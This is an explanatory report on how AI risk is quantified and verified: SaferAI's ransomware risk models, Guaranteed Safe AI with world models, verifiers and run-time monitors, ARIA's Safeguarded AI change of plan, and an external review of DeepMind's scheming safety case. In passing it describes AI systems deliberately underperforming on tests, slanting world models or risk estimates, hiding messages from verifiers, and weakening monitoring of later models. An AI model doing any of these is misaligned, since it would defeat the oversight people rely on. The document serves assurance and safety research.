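Murray and colleagues also publish numbers they do not fully trust so that experts can find out exactly where they disagree. An early example of this approach concerns whether AI could permanently disempower humanity. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. His figures were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. Martin, Chrisman and Englander turned this into an interactive model in *A Model-Based Approach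 to AI Existential Risk* (2023), so that readers could enter other numbers and see how the overall probability changed.

Suppose one reader doubles the third probability, which concerns how much harder it is to build an AI system with safe goals than one that merely looks safe. Another doubles the fifth, which concerns whether failures would grow until humanity permanently lost control. Both get a total of 10%, but different evidence would change each reader's mind. Comparing only the totals would hide this disagreement.

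Splitting a question into steps can also distort the answer. Nine steps at 90% each give a total probability of 39%, while nine at 80% give 13%, so estimating each step ten points more cautiously cuts the total by about two thirds. People who would never give 13% as a direct answer may reach it this way without noticing.

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* made a more basic objection, suggesting that cybersecurity experts could examine the AI system and estimate directly how much damage it will do. The experts could then use everything they know about the system, not just its benchmark scores. The commenter still wanted them to explain their reasoning, perhaps with a model, to make the answer easier to audit. SaferAI replied that it doubted direct estimates would be better, because experts often interpret even narrow questions differently, and broad questions rely more on their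 mental models. Neither side cited a test of which method is more accurate. Reviewers can find errors more easily in the detailed model, such as the one in the ransomware attempts.

### Dependence between the steps

SaferAI lists independence among its main simplifying assumptions, but the modellers ask for the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded. Murray and colleagues say this is enough to make the product correct. That is true if each step can succeed only after all the earlier ones have. But they also say that the order of the steps need not match the order of the attack. When it doesn't, the product can be wrong. A company with poor security is an easier target at every step, much as rain affected both the robot's software and its operator.

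The experts' uncertainty raises a similar problem, because once the simulation has picked an expert, it draws the chance of success at each step separately. If AI turns out to be better than expected at writing malware, it will probably also be better than expected at hiding it. Suppose an attack has nine steps, and an expert thinks the chance of success at each is equally likely to be 70% or 90%. If the simulation draws the nine values separately, the average chance of a successful attack is 13%. If the values are either all 70% or all 90%, it is 21%.

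Factors outside the attack can also affect one another. If AI doubles the success rate and the extra profit attracts twice as many groups, damage quadruples. Defenders who lose more money may also spend more on security, which would reduce the damage. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model the link between success and the number of attackers. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related, and Jackson and colleagues warn that estimating all these links could add more uncertainty than it removes.

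### At best a lower bound

The workshop participants thought that many current models may in effect give lower bounds on risk because they cover only part of the possible harm. For example, the nine cyber scenarios do not include self-spreading programs that destroy data, which *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models separately. Murray and colleagues also leave out other routes to success within each scenario, although they mention a standard way to account for them.

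Another gap is that the method probably underestimates risk when rare disasters cause most of the damage, as Murray and colleagues concede. If 999 attacks cost $0.8 million each and one costs $10 billion, the average is $10.8 million, but an expert who thinks about an ordinary attack will give a number near $0.8 million. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling the extremes separately.

A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous. If the limit is $2 billion a year and the chosen scenarios already add up to $3 billion, the system exceeds the limit regardless of the missing scenarios. But if they add up to $1 billion, the missing scenarios could still push the total over the limit, so the bound can't show that the system is safe enough, as a safety case must.

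Even the lower bound is valid only if the estimates for the chosen scenarios aren't too high. They could be too high, because the models assume that defences never improve and safeguards never stop anyone.

### Benchmarks as evidence

Benchmarks provide better evidence of what an AI system can do than of how often people will use it to cause harm. Some of the links between benchmarks and risk estimates in the SaferAI models are also weak. The modellers use Cybench to estimate how much AI would help criminals negotiate a ransom, reasoning that its cryptography tasks give some idea of how well the criminals could encrypt the victim's files. They admit that neither Cybench nor the other benchmark they use is ideal for this.

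Once AI systems can solve every task in the test, the risk model also gives the same estimate for all of them, however much they improve. If the testers fail to bring out everything a system can do, or the system deliberately underperforms, every risk model that uses its score will underestimate the risk. Murray and colleagues expect that if a model included the probability of such a failure, its estimate would depend on that probability more than on any other parameter.

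### AI experts judging AI

SaferAI uses simulated experts because they are cheap enough to make thousands of estimates. Its researchers tested whether the estimates made sense. They generally rose for more capable attackers, fell for stronger defences and differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points when the researchers swapped one benchmark for the other. The estimates also closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts.

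These tests mostly measure consistency, and an estimator can be consistently wrong. The estimates were also sometimes inconsistent. In the ransomware study, some simulated experts estimated that an AI system able to solve a harder task would help attackers less than one that could solve only easier tasks. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave the same answer for every level of AI capability, and another gave a figure three times lower than the baseline.

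Jackson and colleagues raise the problem of circularity, since developers would be using AI systems to estimate the danger of similar systems, which may share their blind spots. A more capable system might also recognise what the estimates are for and slant them. The simulated experts in the ransomware study gave lower risk estimates than the humans, though nobody knows which group was more accurate. Underestimating risk is the more dangerous error in a safety case. The workshop paper recommends combining AI estimates with human oversight and testing them against known answers wherever possible.

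### Testing a model of something that has not happened

Insurers can check a flood model against past floods, but there are no past AI-enabled catastrophes to check a risk model against, and the models are meant to help prevent one. SaferAI has not yet tested its models on incident data, even for ordinary cybercrime.

Murray and colleagues argue that a model with numbers can at least be refuted. If it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, the modellers will have to revise it. However, *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* finds the records too incomplete to show a gradual increase due to AI. A tenfold rise in the ransomware scenario would add about $900 million a year, which is 0.3% of the total if all cybercrime costs $300 billion. Murray and colleagues suggest looking at narrower quantities that security companies can observe, such as the number of attacks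 per group.

The workshop participants proposed building several models with different assumptions and comparing them, as climate scientists do. If the results differ, the modellers can look for the assumption responsible. Similar results are harder to interpret, because models built from the same benchmarks and the judgments of the same few experts can share errors. Weather forecasters can check their models against new weather every day and give more weight to those that have predicted well, but AI risk modellers have fewer outcomes to check against.

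Another proposal is to check whether a model's results are stable, for example whether the same factors remain the most important when different experts supply the numbers. The workshop paper presents this as a test of coherence, not accuracy. A stable ranking is no evidence that the total risk estimate is right. In the SaferAI models, a factor's share of the increase in risk depends only on how much AI multiplies that factor, so if the baseline had 100 ransomware groups instead of 10, the shares would be the same but the damage would be ten times higher.

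Such risk modeling may still be useful. SaferAI's summary compares its models to the 1975 study that introduced probabilistic methods to American reactor safety. The NRC partly rejected that study's findings in 1979. But the study had identified seemingly minor events as the main source of risk, and the Three Mile Island accident began with such events that same year. Reactor analysts did have the advantage of years of records on how often pumps and valves fail.

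Uplift trials could provide similar data for AI. Researchers give some participants an AI system, withhold it from others and compare how many in each group complete a task, such as breaking into a test network. The modellers can predict the result beforehand and then compare their prediction with it. Murray and colleagues plan to preregister such predictions.

The trials would have to be fairly large. If 12 of 40 novices succeed with AI and 6 of 40 succeed without it, AI appears to double their chances, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 4.8 times. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from 1.5 to 2.6 times. A trial also tests only the AI systems available at the time, and nobody can recruit a government's best hackers for an experiment. A trial could check the estimates for a few steps of an attack, but not the estimates the human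 and simulated experts disagreed about most, which were how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage they would do.

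## Models written by AI, and guarantees that rest on them

SaferAI needed nine experts and eight weeks to quantify one ransomware scenario. A safety case for a general-purpose AI system could need many more scenarios, so researchers are trying to get AI to write the models. Some also want to go beyond estimating risk and use a written model of the world to prove that an AI system's actions are safe.

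### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the best-known version of this idea. The group includes Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. They argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, for example, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They propose three components instead:

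- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks the system against both and produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof that the chance of breaking the specification is below one in a million.

The specification for a machine that makes DNA to order might require it to refuse any sequence that could help someone make a pathogen. The world model would relate molecular structure to disease. The AI system that designs the sequences could remain a black box, because the verifier would check each design before the machine made it.

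A small example shows what such a proof can look like. Take a simplified version of the taxiing aircraft. At each step it moves a metre towards the centre line with probability 0.9 and a metre away with probability 0.1. The specification is that it must not stray 8 metres from the line. Give each distance *d* the score

*V*(*d*) = 9ᵈ⁻⁸

which is 1 at 8 metres. A step away from the line multiplies the score by 9 and a step towards it divides the score by 9, so the average score after a step is (0.1 × 9 + 0.9 / 9) × *V* = *V*. The score therefore doesn't rise on average. An aircraft 2 metres out starts with a score of 9⁻⁶, or about 2 in a million, and this is also the highest possible chance that it reaches 8 metres before it gets back to the line. If the chance were higher, the average score would have risen.

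Mathematicians call a function like *V* a certificate. Finding one can be very hard, but checking this one takes a line of arithmetic.

However, the proof is only about the model of the aircraft. Suppose that in the dark the real aircraft moves away from the line with probability 0.2. One of the proof's assumptions is then false, and although the proof contains no mistake, the aircraft's chance of reaching 8 metres is about 230 in a million, over 100 times the proved limit.

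### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The examples in the last column are added here:

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system's design | A chatbot that engineers have only tested with prompts |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that predicts the next camera image |
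| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to known human-made models | An AI system that proposes many robot programs, including the one with rain |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | The rain program, after experts have checked every line |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics | A braking model derived from mechanics by proof |
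| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | A proof that a program sorts any list correctly |

The models in earlier sections could reach level 3 at best, because their probabilities come from data and judgement rather than from physics. Dalrymple and colleagues put handwritten models at level 4 or 5, which is hard to reconcile with their own definitions, because an engineer who writes a robot program by hand has not derived it from the laws of physics.

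They expect programs written by language models to reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. So the same program could be at level 2 before an audit and level 3 after it. The definition of level 3 does not specify what a full audit involves.

### How quickly a guarantee weakens

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system meets its specification for *n* steps in the model. The system should then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

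(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1 in 10,000 and *n* at 10,000 steps, this is 0.37. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 10,000 steps in under 17 minutes. Keeping the figure at 0.99 for that long would require the chance of an error to be about one in a million per step.

The 0.37 is a floor on the chance that the model is right at every step. It isn't a forecast of harm, because the model can be wrong about the colour of a bus without anyone getting hurt. The floor also depends on how the errors are related. The formula holds only if the chance of an error is at most 1 in 10,000 at every step, however well the model has done up to then. If 1 in 10,000 is only the overall chance of an error at each step, the floor is zero, because it might be certain that exactly one of the 10,000 steps will go wrong. If the model is either right at every step or wrong at every step, the floor is 0.9999.

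In each case ε is a judgement from outside the proof, like a reviewer's confidence in a safety argument.

### Programs written by language models

An AI system can act as a world model itself, by predicting what happens next, or it can write a program that makes the predictions. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) favours the second approach when people need to verify the result, because the program runs the same way every time and a reviewer can inspect it separately from the AI that wrote it. In *LLM-BI*, a proof of concept, Huang (2025) had a language model write the prior and likelihood for a linear regression, one of the simplest models in statistics, from a single description of the problem.

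In a harder test, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (*Calibration, Not Compilation*, 2026) asked nine language models to write probabilistic programs for nine kinds of statistical problem, using plain descriptions that gave no hint about which distribution to use. Most of the programs ran, but between 15% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 47% (GPT-4o-mini) of those that ran were statistically wrong. Xu and colleagues found the errors by comparing each program's predictions for new data with those of a program known to be correct. Conventional software tests, which check that a program runs and returns numbers of the right form, caught none of them. Companies have since released stronger models, so current error rates may be lower.

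Such an error can be a single word of code and still matter for safety. Suppose a fleet averages two near misses a month, and an AI system models the monthly count with a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts. Under that model, fewer than one month in 20,000 should have ten or more near misses. But the Poisson distribution assumes that the variance equals the mean. If bad weather makes near misses cluster, so that the variance is really 10, a negative binomial distribution fits better, and under it about one month in 27 should have ten or more.

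Xu and colleagues caught many errors by simulating data from each fitted program and comparing features such as its spread and largest value with those of the real data. In a separate set of 200 programs with planted errors, such checks found 62% to 78% of them. They found 88% when the checker could also compare the program with a correct one, which a reviewer of a safety case would not have.

They then asked the language models to repair their own faulty programs. Seven of the more capable models succeeded 84% of the time when they saw the results of the statistical checks, and 71% of the time when they saw a code review by another language model. When told only that the program had passed its software tests, they succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 46% when told only that something might be wrong. Human reviewers might also miss faults if a safety case lists thousands of passed tests.

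Fitting the data isn't enough either. In *CASSANDRA* (2026), Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues had a small language model build world models of two simulated businesses, a coffee shop and a theme park, from written documentation and records of past play. The language model wrote code for fixed rules, such as what a purchase costs, and helped draw a causal graph for uncertain quantities, such as the number of customers. In the theme park, the finished code was right 94.5% of the time when predicting whether an action was allowed, up from 85.9% for the first draft.

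The coffee shop example shows that a model can fit the data well and still mislead. A planning program used the world model to run the shop for 50 days and ended with an average budget of 9,951. When Lymperopoulos and colleagues replaced the graph with a chain that linked the variables in random order, the budget fell to 988, even though the chain predicted customer numbers slightly better, with a typical error of 30 instead of 33. A planning program tries actions that are rare in the records, so it needs a model that gets cause and effect right, as a safety engineer does.

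The causal graph is also an example of a partly readable model. It contains a false link between the stocks of coffee and milk, which Lymperopoulos and colleagues point out and any reader can see. Neural networks compute the probabilities at each point in the graph, though, so a reader can check which variables affect customer numbers but not by how much.

### Auditing a model that is too long to read

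Suppose an AI system writes a 100,000-line model of a city's traffic, and a reviewer has time to read 3,000 lines chosen at random. If 100 lines contain mistakes, the reviewer has a 95% chance of reading at least one of them. If only one line contains a critical mistake, the chance of reading it is 3%. Random sampling can therefore show that a model contains many mistakes, but it's a poor way to find a single critical one.

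The reviewer can do better by starting from the safety claim. Software can pick out the lines that affect the predicted number of collisions, and these may be only a small part of the model. To look for omissions, the reviewer can list known hazards before opening the model and then check whether it includes them. This resembles the test at level 2, where people check whether a generator of models assigns enough probability to human-made models.

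An AI reviewer has time to read everything, but it may have the same blind spots as the AI writer. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes an earlier system in which language models write a probabilistic program, criticise its fit and choose the next experiment. If none of their outputs mentions rain, the loop can run indefinitely without collecting data on it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a model used to evaluate a system is good evidence only if it is independent enough of that system. A model from another developer may help less than hoped, given how correlated the errors of differently trained image classifiers were.

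The worst case is an AI system that slants the model in its own favour. It could leave out one rare hazard, and no comparison with past data would reveal the gap, because the hazard wouldn't be in the data. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the proposal's co-authors, therefore advises against fully automating the writing of world models. It suggests training narrow AI systems to help human experts write models that people can still audit.

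The reply also proposes a defence against AI systems that hide messages or side effects in their answers. The verifier would require a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so the AI system could only give that answer or decline. This works for a problem with one solution but not for a world model, because many different models fit the same data and the AI system could slant the result by choosing among them.

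Neither Xu and colleagues nor Lymperopoulos and colleagues report asking people to review the AI-written models, so their studies offer no evidence on how many errors human reviewers would catch. Researchers could measure this fairly easily by planting errors in AI-written programs, as SaferAI did to test its expert reviewer, and counting how many the reviewers find in a day.

### Is the world too complicated?

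Many critics of Guaranteed Safe AI doubt that anyone can write a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson objects that a proof will only ever be about "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world.

The reply accepts this but argues that a model can be vague and still be true. A model that only puts an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature supports a guarantee as long as the temperature does stay below 50. Engineers call such a model a sound over-approximation because it allows everything that can happen, and probably some things that can't. For example, someone trying to show that a virus won't infect people could check every protein in the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This wouldn't require simulating a whole human body.

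The author admits that this rule would also block some useful gene therapies, so caution has a drawback here, as it did with the wide range for the delivery robot's operator. The rule would still allow a virus that destroys crops. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that over-approximations can be both sound and useful. Another, on a second copy of the reply, asks how anyone would over-approximate human psychology. The reply's author concedes that the approach is poorly suited to chatbots and to problems that depend on what particular people do, and recommends it for things like power grids and supply chains. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest leaving people's choices open in the model instead of predicting them, which keeps the model readable but can make the guarantee very weak.

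Dalrymple and colleagues have two further replies. First, they argue that an AI system could only be a serious danger if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that accurate models of the world are possible. But an attacker only needs to understand the world well enough for one plan to work, whereas the verifier's model has to cover everything the system might do. The attacker's knowledge may also be in a neural network that nobody can read. Second, they argue that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and writing a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write one, but it doesn't show that the model will be accurate enough for a proof to mean much.

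### Proofs and definitions of harm

Critics also doubt that anyone can prove much about a rich model. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that proofs about even fairly simple software have taken specialists a great deal of work, but they expect AI to do most of that work. People wouldn't have to read the proofs, because a checking program of a few hundred lines can confirm them. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann accepts that it may be impossible to prove exactly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She hopes that AI systems can instead learn certificates like the aircraft's score, which a small, trusted program then checks.

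Dickson grants that AI will help with proofs but thinks it is harder to write the model and the specification, which must be done first. The aircraft's specification is easy to write because it only requires the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the line. It is very hard to write one for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person's life, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Engineers can use a substitute that is easier to measure, such as whether the advice mentions a dangerous drug, but a capable system might satisfy the substitute and still do harm.

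Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety have to define what they want at some point, and that AI can help by finding cases where two definitions disagree. The reply to critics makes a more modest proposal, which is to define only the states a particular system must avoid, without trying to capture human values. This makes specifications practical for machines with a limited job, but leaves out most of what people do with general-purpose AI.

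### Comparing the model with events as they happen

If the model may be wrong, engineers can check it while the system runs. A run-time monitor compares incoming observations with the model's predictions, and if they differ too much, it hands control to a simpler backup system.

For the taxiing aircraft, the monitor could check whether the chance of moving away from the line has risen from 0.1 to 0.2. It starts a number at 1, doubles it whenever the aircraft moves away and multiplies it by 8/9 whenever the aircraft moves closer. If the model is right, the number stays the same on average (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1), so the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. If the true chance of moving away is 0.2, the number typically reaches 1,000 after about 160 steps. The engineers would have to reset the number regularly, because a long spell in good light would make it so small that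 it would take longer to reach 1,000 once it got dark.

Monitoring works here because the aircraft moves all the time, but it would be far too slow for rare events. A monitor also has to measure the right quantity, and it can't help prevent an accident that comes without earlier signs of trouble.

The guarantees here hold only if the model is right, and the monitor checks part of that condition. One commenter on the reply likes the idea of monitoring but thinks it would be "entirely pointless" if there really were a guarantee. That would be true if the guarantee were unconditional.

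The backup needs its own evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can safely switch off a self-driving car's controller in traffic, so the backup must be able to bring the car to a safe state. Such a backup can make the verifier's job easier. In one design that the reply describes, the verifier only has to prove, a couple of steps ahead, that the system will stay in states from which the backup can still bring it to safety, rather than prove that the main controller is safe in the long run.

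Critics object that guarantees may be feasible only over short periods. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using short guarantees anyway and renewing them. If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, a guarantee for 100 steps holds with probability at least 0.99. But if 100 such guarantees in a row rely on the same model, the lower bound on the probability that they all hold is only 0.37. Renewal helps only if someone or something notices the model's errors between renewals. If a monitor and backup dealt with 99% of those errors before they caused harm, the lower bound over all 10,000 steps would return to 0.99.

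### ARIA's change of plan

The largest attempt to build these models and guarantees has changed its plans. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to control the risks of other AI systems. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* offered £18 million to a single organisation to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper would require.

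ARIA cancelled that award before choosing a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had improved faster than he expected, so AI companies would probably soon develop many of the abilities he had planned to fund. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he has since left the post and turned to an approach based on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true.

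Ammann, who took over as director, published the new plan in May 2026. It moves the £18 million into software tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs. The programme will also stop trying to build an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers, which Ammann now thinks is unlikely to come in time. Instead, it will try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet.

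Software is a sensible place to start because its world models can be short. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how an AI system could translate a program from one language to another with a guarantee. The world model consists of the limits on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can and can't do, which an expert could read in an afternoon. An American military programme has already put formally verified software into a crewed helicopter, and the software withstood sustained attacks by testers. But the proofs for some verified systems relied on assumptions about the hardware's physical properties, and hackers used those properties to break in.

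Ammann wants to move on to physical systems, such as energy networks and medical devices, and to scientific models, such as those of epidemics and the climate. She suggests that for scientific models the tools might have to check consistency rather than correctness, which would be a much weaker result.

Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. The programme is funding tools that help them find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. She considers it an open question how far AI can help with this work, since that depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI systems are. She also asks how an outsider can know that a proof applies to the system in front of them and not to another version of it.

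## How reviewers can challenge the assumptions

A reviewer who starts with the numbers in a risk model can easily spend weeks on figures that make no difference to the decision. A better order is:

1. Settle which decision the model supports and what it covers.
2. Get a description of the system and of the place where it will work.
3. List the hazards before reading the developer's list.
4. Trace each number to its source.
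5. Change the model's structure as well as its numbers.
6. Find out what it would take to reverse the verdict.
7. Compare the model's predictions with data the modellers have not seen.
8. Write a counter-case, a structured argument that the developer has not shown the system to be safe.

### Before opening the model

For the delivery robots, the decision might be whether to keep the fleet running in one city for another year. That decision determines the limit (0.5 collisions), the number of crossings (100,000) and the people at risk. If the company later cites the model to support a launch in a second city, the reviewer has to start again, because the traffic, weather and operators' workload may all differ.

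The reviewer also needs to know what the system includes. A useful description would cover the camera, the perception software, the video link, the operator and the number of robots each operator watches. A reviewer can then notice that the program doesn't account for a frozen video link.

Reading the developer's hazard list first tends to narrow a reviewer's own ideas. Two lists made separately also give a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Suppose the developer lists 30 hazards and the reviewer lists 20, with 15 on both lists. The developer found three quarters of the reviewer's hazards. If it found three quarters of all hazards, there are 40 in total, and 5 are on neither list. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, from the share of tagged animals in a second catch. The estimate is probably too low here, because a hazard that one engineer overlooks is often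 hard for others to see.

### Numbers and structure

For each number, the reviewer asks who measured it, under what conditions, and whether those conditions match the way the model uses it. A number without a source may be right, but the reviewer should treat it as an opinion and ask whose opinion it is.

Varying a model's numbers will not reveal that its structure is wrong. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama put seven of a reactor's eleven pressure relief valves out of action early on, and the other four after five and a half hours. That October, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) analyzed the fire. It treated the loss of the last four valves as a random event with an exponential waiting time, which gave a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner than they did.

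Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) pointed out in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that those four valves worked by compressed air from a shared tank, which had run out. By the analysts' reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank of petrol has about a one in seven chance of going 500 miles on the next. Varying the five-and-a-half-hour figure would not have shown a reviewer that the model left out the air tank.

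For the robots, a reviewer might assume that failures depend on the weather instead of being independent, which triples the estimated risk without changing either average. A more thorough version of this check is to build several models with different structures, as climate scientists do.

### Reversing the verdict

An ordinary sensitivity analysis starts with a range for each input, and the choice of range can be arbitrary. Suppose an engineer varies the operator's 90% catch rate by a tenth either way, from 81% to 99%. The first robot program, which treats the failures as independent, gives between 0.38 and 0.02 collisions a year. If the engineer instead enters a 10% failure rate and varies that by a tenth, from 9% to 11%, the result stays between 0.18 and 0.22. The robots pass in both analyses, and neither shows how much worse the operators would have to be for the robots to fail.

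A reversal analysis starts from the limit and works backwards. In the same program, the expected number of collisions a year is

100,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 × (1 − catch) × 0.10 = 2 × (1 − catch)

At a catch rate of 90% this is 0.2. It reaches the limit of 0.5 when the catch rate falls to 75%, and any lower rate reverses the conclusion. The reviewer can now focus on whether operators could be catching fewer than three quarters of the vehicles the software misses.

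Sampling error is unlikely to explain a reversal. If the 90% comes from 50 drills in which operators caught 45 vehicles, the true rate in drills is at least 80%, at 95% confidence. Rain is a more likely reason, because it lowers the catch rate on real misses to 70%. That gives 0.6 collisions a year, and the robots fail.

The reviewer can do the same for every assumption in the program (the sources here are invented):

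| Assumption | Value in the program | Limit reached at | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossings on which a vehicle comes | 2% | 5% | Traffic counts on the robots' routes |
| Vehicles the software misses | 1% | 2.5% | Labelled video |
| Misses the operator fails to catch | 10% | 25% | Drills on random crossings |
| Uncaught misses that end in a collision | 10% | 25% | One engineer's estimate |
| Joint failures, relative to independence | 1 | 2.5 | None |

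Every row has the same margin, a factor of 2.5, because the program multiplies its inputs. The rows differ in how well their sources rule out an error that large. Traffic counts are unlikely to be off by that much, but one engineer's estimate could be. Nobody has any evidence for the last row, where the rain program gives a value of 3.

The margin is smaller if several inputs are wrong together. The robots would fail if the software missed 1.6% of vehicles and the operator failed to catch 16% of those, or if all four percentages were 26% too low. A reviewer should look for reasons several inputs might be wrong in the same direction, such as measurements that all come from one mild summer. If the reviewer finds no believable change that reverses the verdict, the company has a much better argument for safety than the figure of 0.2 alone provides.

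### Withheld data and a counter-case

The reviewer can ask the company to hold back some data until the modellers have finished, then test the model's predictions against it. This test can show that predictions are wrong even if they looked plausible in a prior predictive check.

Collisions are too rare for this test, but the reviewer can use drills. Suppose the company has held back 20 drills that took place in rain. The first program predicts 2 failures. If operators actually fail half the time in rain, there will be about 10, and the chance of 10 or more under the first program is less than 1 in 100,000. Twenty drills from all kinds of weather would probably not have revealed the error, because the program's average failure rate is correct. The reviewer has to suspect that rain matters before choosing which drills to hold back, which is one reason to list the hazards early.

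The reviewer can then write a short counter-case. The company needs operators to catch at least 75% of missed vehicles. It measured their catch rate on random crossings, a tenth of which were in rain. But more than half of the misses happen in rain, where the held-back drills show that operators do much worse. The company has therefore not shown that the catch rate is high enough.

This does not prove that the robots are dangerous, and the company could answer it with recordings of real misses. The company could also keep the robots off the road in rain, which would cut the expected collisions to 0.05 a year.

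### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) carried out many of these steps on a real safety case. Google DeepMind had argued in 2025 that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The company claimed that the model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and where it is running. After five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, the company concluded that the model did not have what it would need.

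Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, co-authored Assurance 2.0, the method they used. They had little contact with Google DeepMind beyond a clarification of the main claim at the start and an invitation to comment on a draft at the end.

The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it as research. They came up with 14 possible purposes. The case also did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

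The reviewers also had no model of the system. It was unclear whether the claim covered only the language model or also the software that gives it instructions, memory and tools. The reviewers drew their own diagram with eleven components, including the person who sets the task, the safety monitors and the staff who can intervene. Google DeepMind's tests covered only one of these components, the language model.

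The reviewers had no model of the environment either. The safety case was for "internal deployment", which could mean deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls Android, Chrome and Search. The reviewers also lacked a hazard log, a risk limit and an estimate of the risk that remained after precautions. Google DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but did not tie this to anything measurable. The reviewers point out that the case relies on the model lacking some abilities, such as planning, that developers are trying to improve.

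The reviewers worked out their own routes to severe harm. In one, a misaligned model that helps write Google's code slightly weakens the monitoring that a later, more capable model will have to get past. In another, engineers hand over so much work to models that they no longer understand their own systems well enough to notice a fault. No model is misaligned in this second route, and it requires neither stealth nor situational awareness. The reviewers had already read the safety case when they did this analysis, though they recommend that reviewers do it before seeing the developer's.

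They also looked for counter-examples to the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

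Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, but the CrowdStrike outage refutes the premise as worded. The outage is less direct evidence about scheming, because it was an accident. Someone who wanted to cause such an outage would have to make the harmful change look ordinary. The example therefore suggests that a schemer would need some stealth, but might need less than the most skilled humans have.

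Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests depended on whether the model realised that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. Of the five stealth tests, they thought two gave meaningful support to the safety case and two were weak evidence against it. Overall, they judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model lacks the abilities the tests measured, but only weak evidence that it lacks the abilities that would matter in use.

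They declined to publish numerical likelihoods for these judgements. Any numbers would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to real use. The overlap alone could have made a calculation very misleading. Suppose each test doubles the odds that the model lacks situational awareness. Eleven independent tests would multiply the odds by 2,048, but if the overlap meant they provided only as much evidence as three independent tests, they would multiply the odds by 8. The two reviewers who tried weighing the evidence formally said the exercise helped them examine it from different angles, but they did not find the results directly useful.

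The team then wrote three counter-cases:

- **Evaluations.** The tests are too narrow to show that the model lacks these abilities, and Google DeepMind did not rule out that it had deliberately underperformed.
- **Human oversight.** The safety case does not specify who reviews the model's work or who can stop it. AI systems can also work faster than people and produce more than people can check.
- **Testing the product alone.** Good results say little about later versions of the model, about whether anyone tampered with the testing software, or about whether the company will maintain its oversight under commercial pressure.

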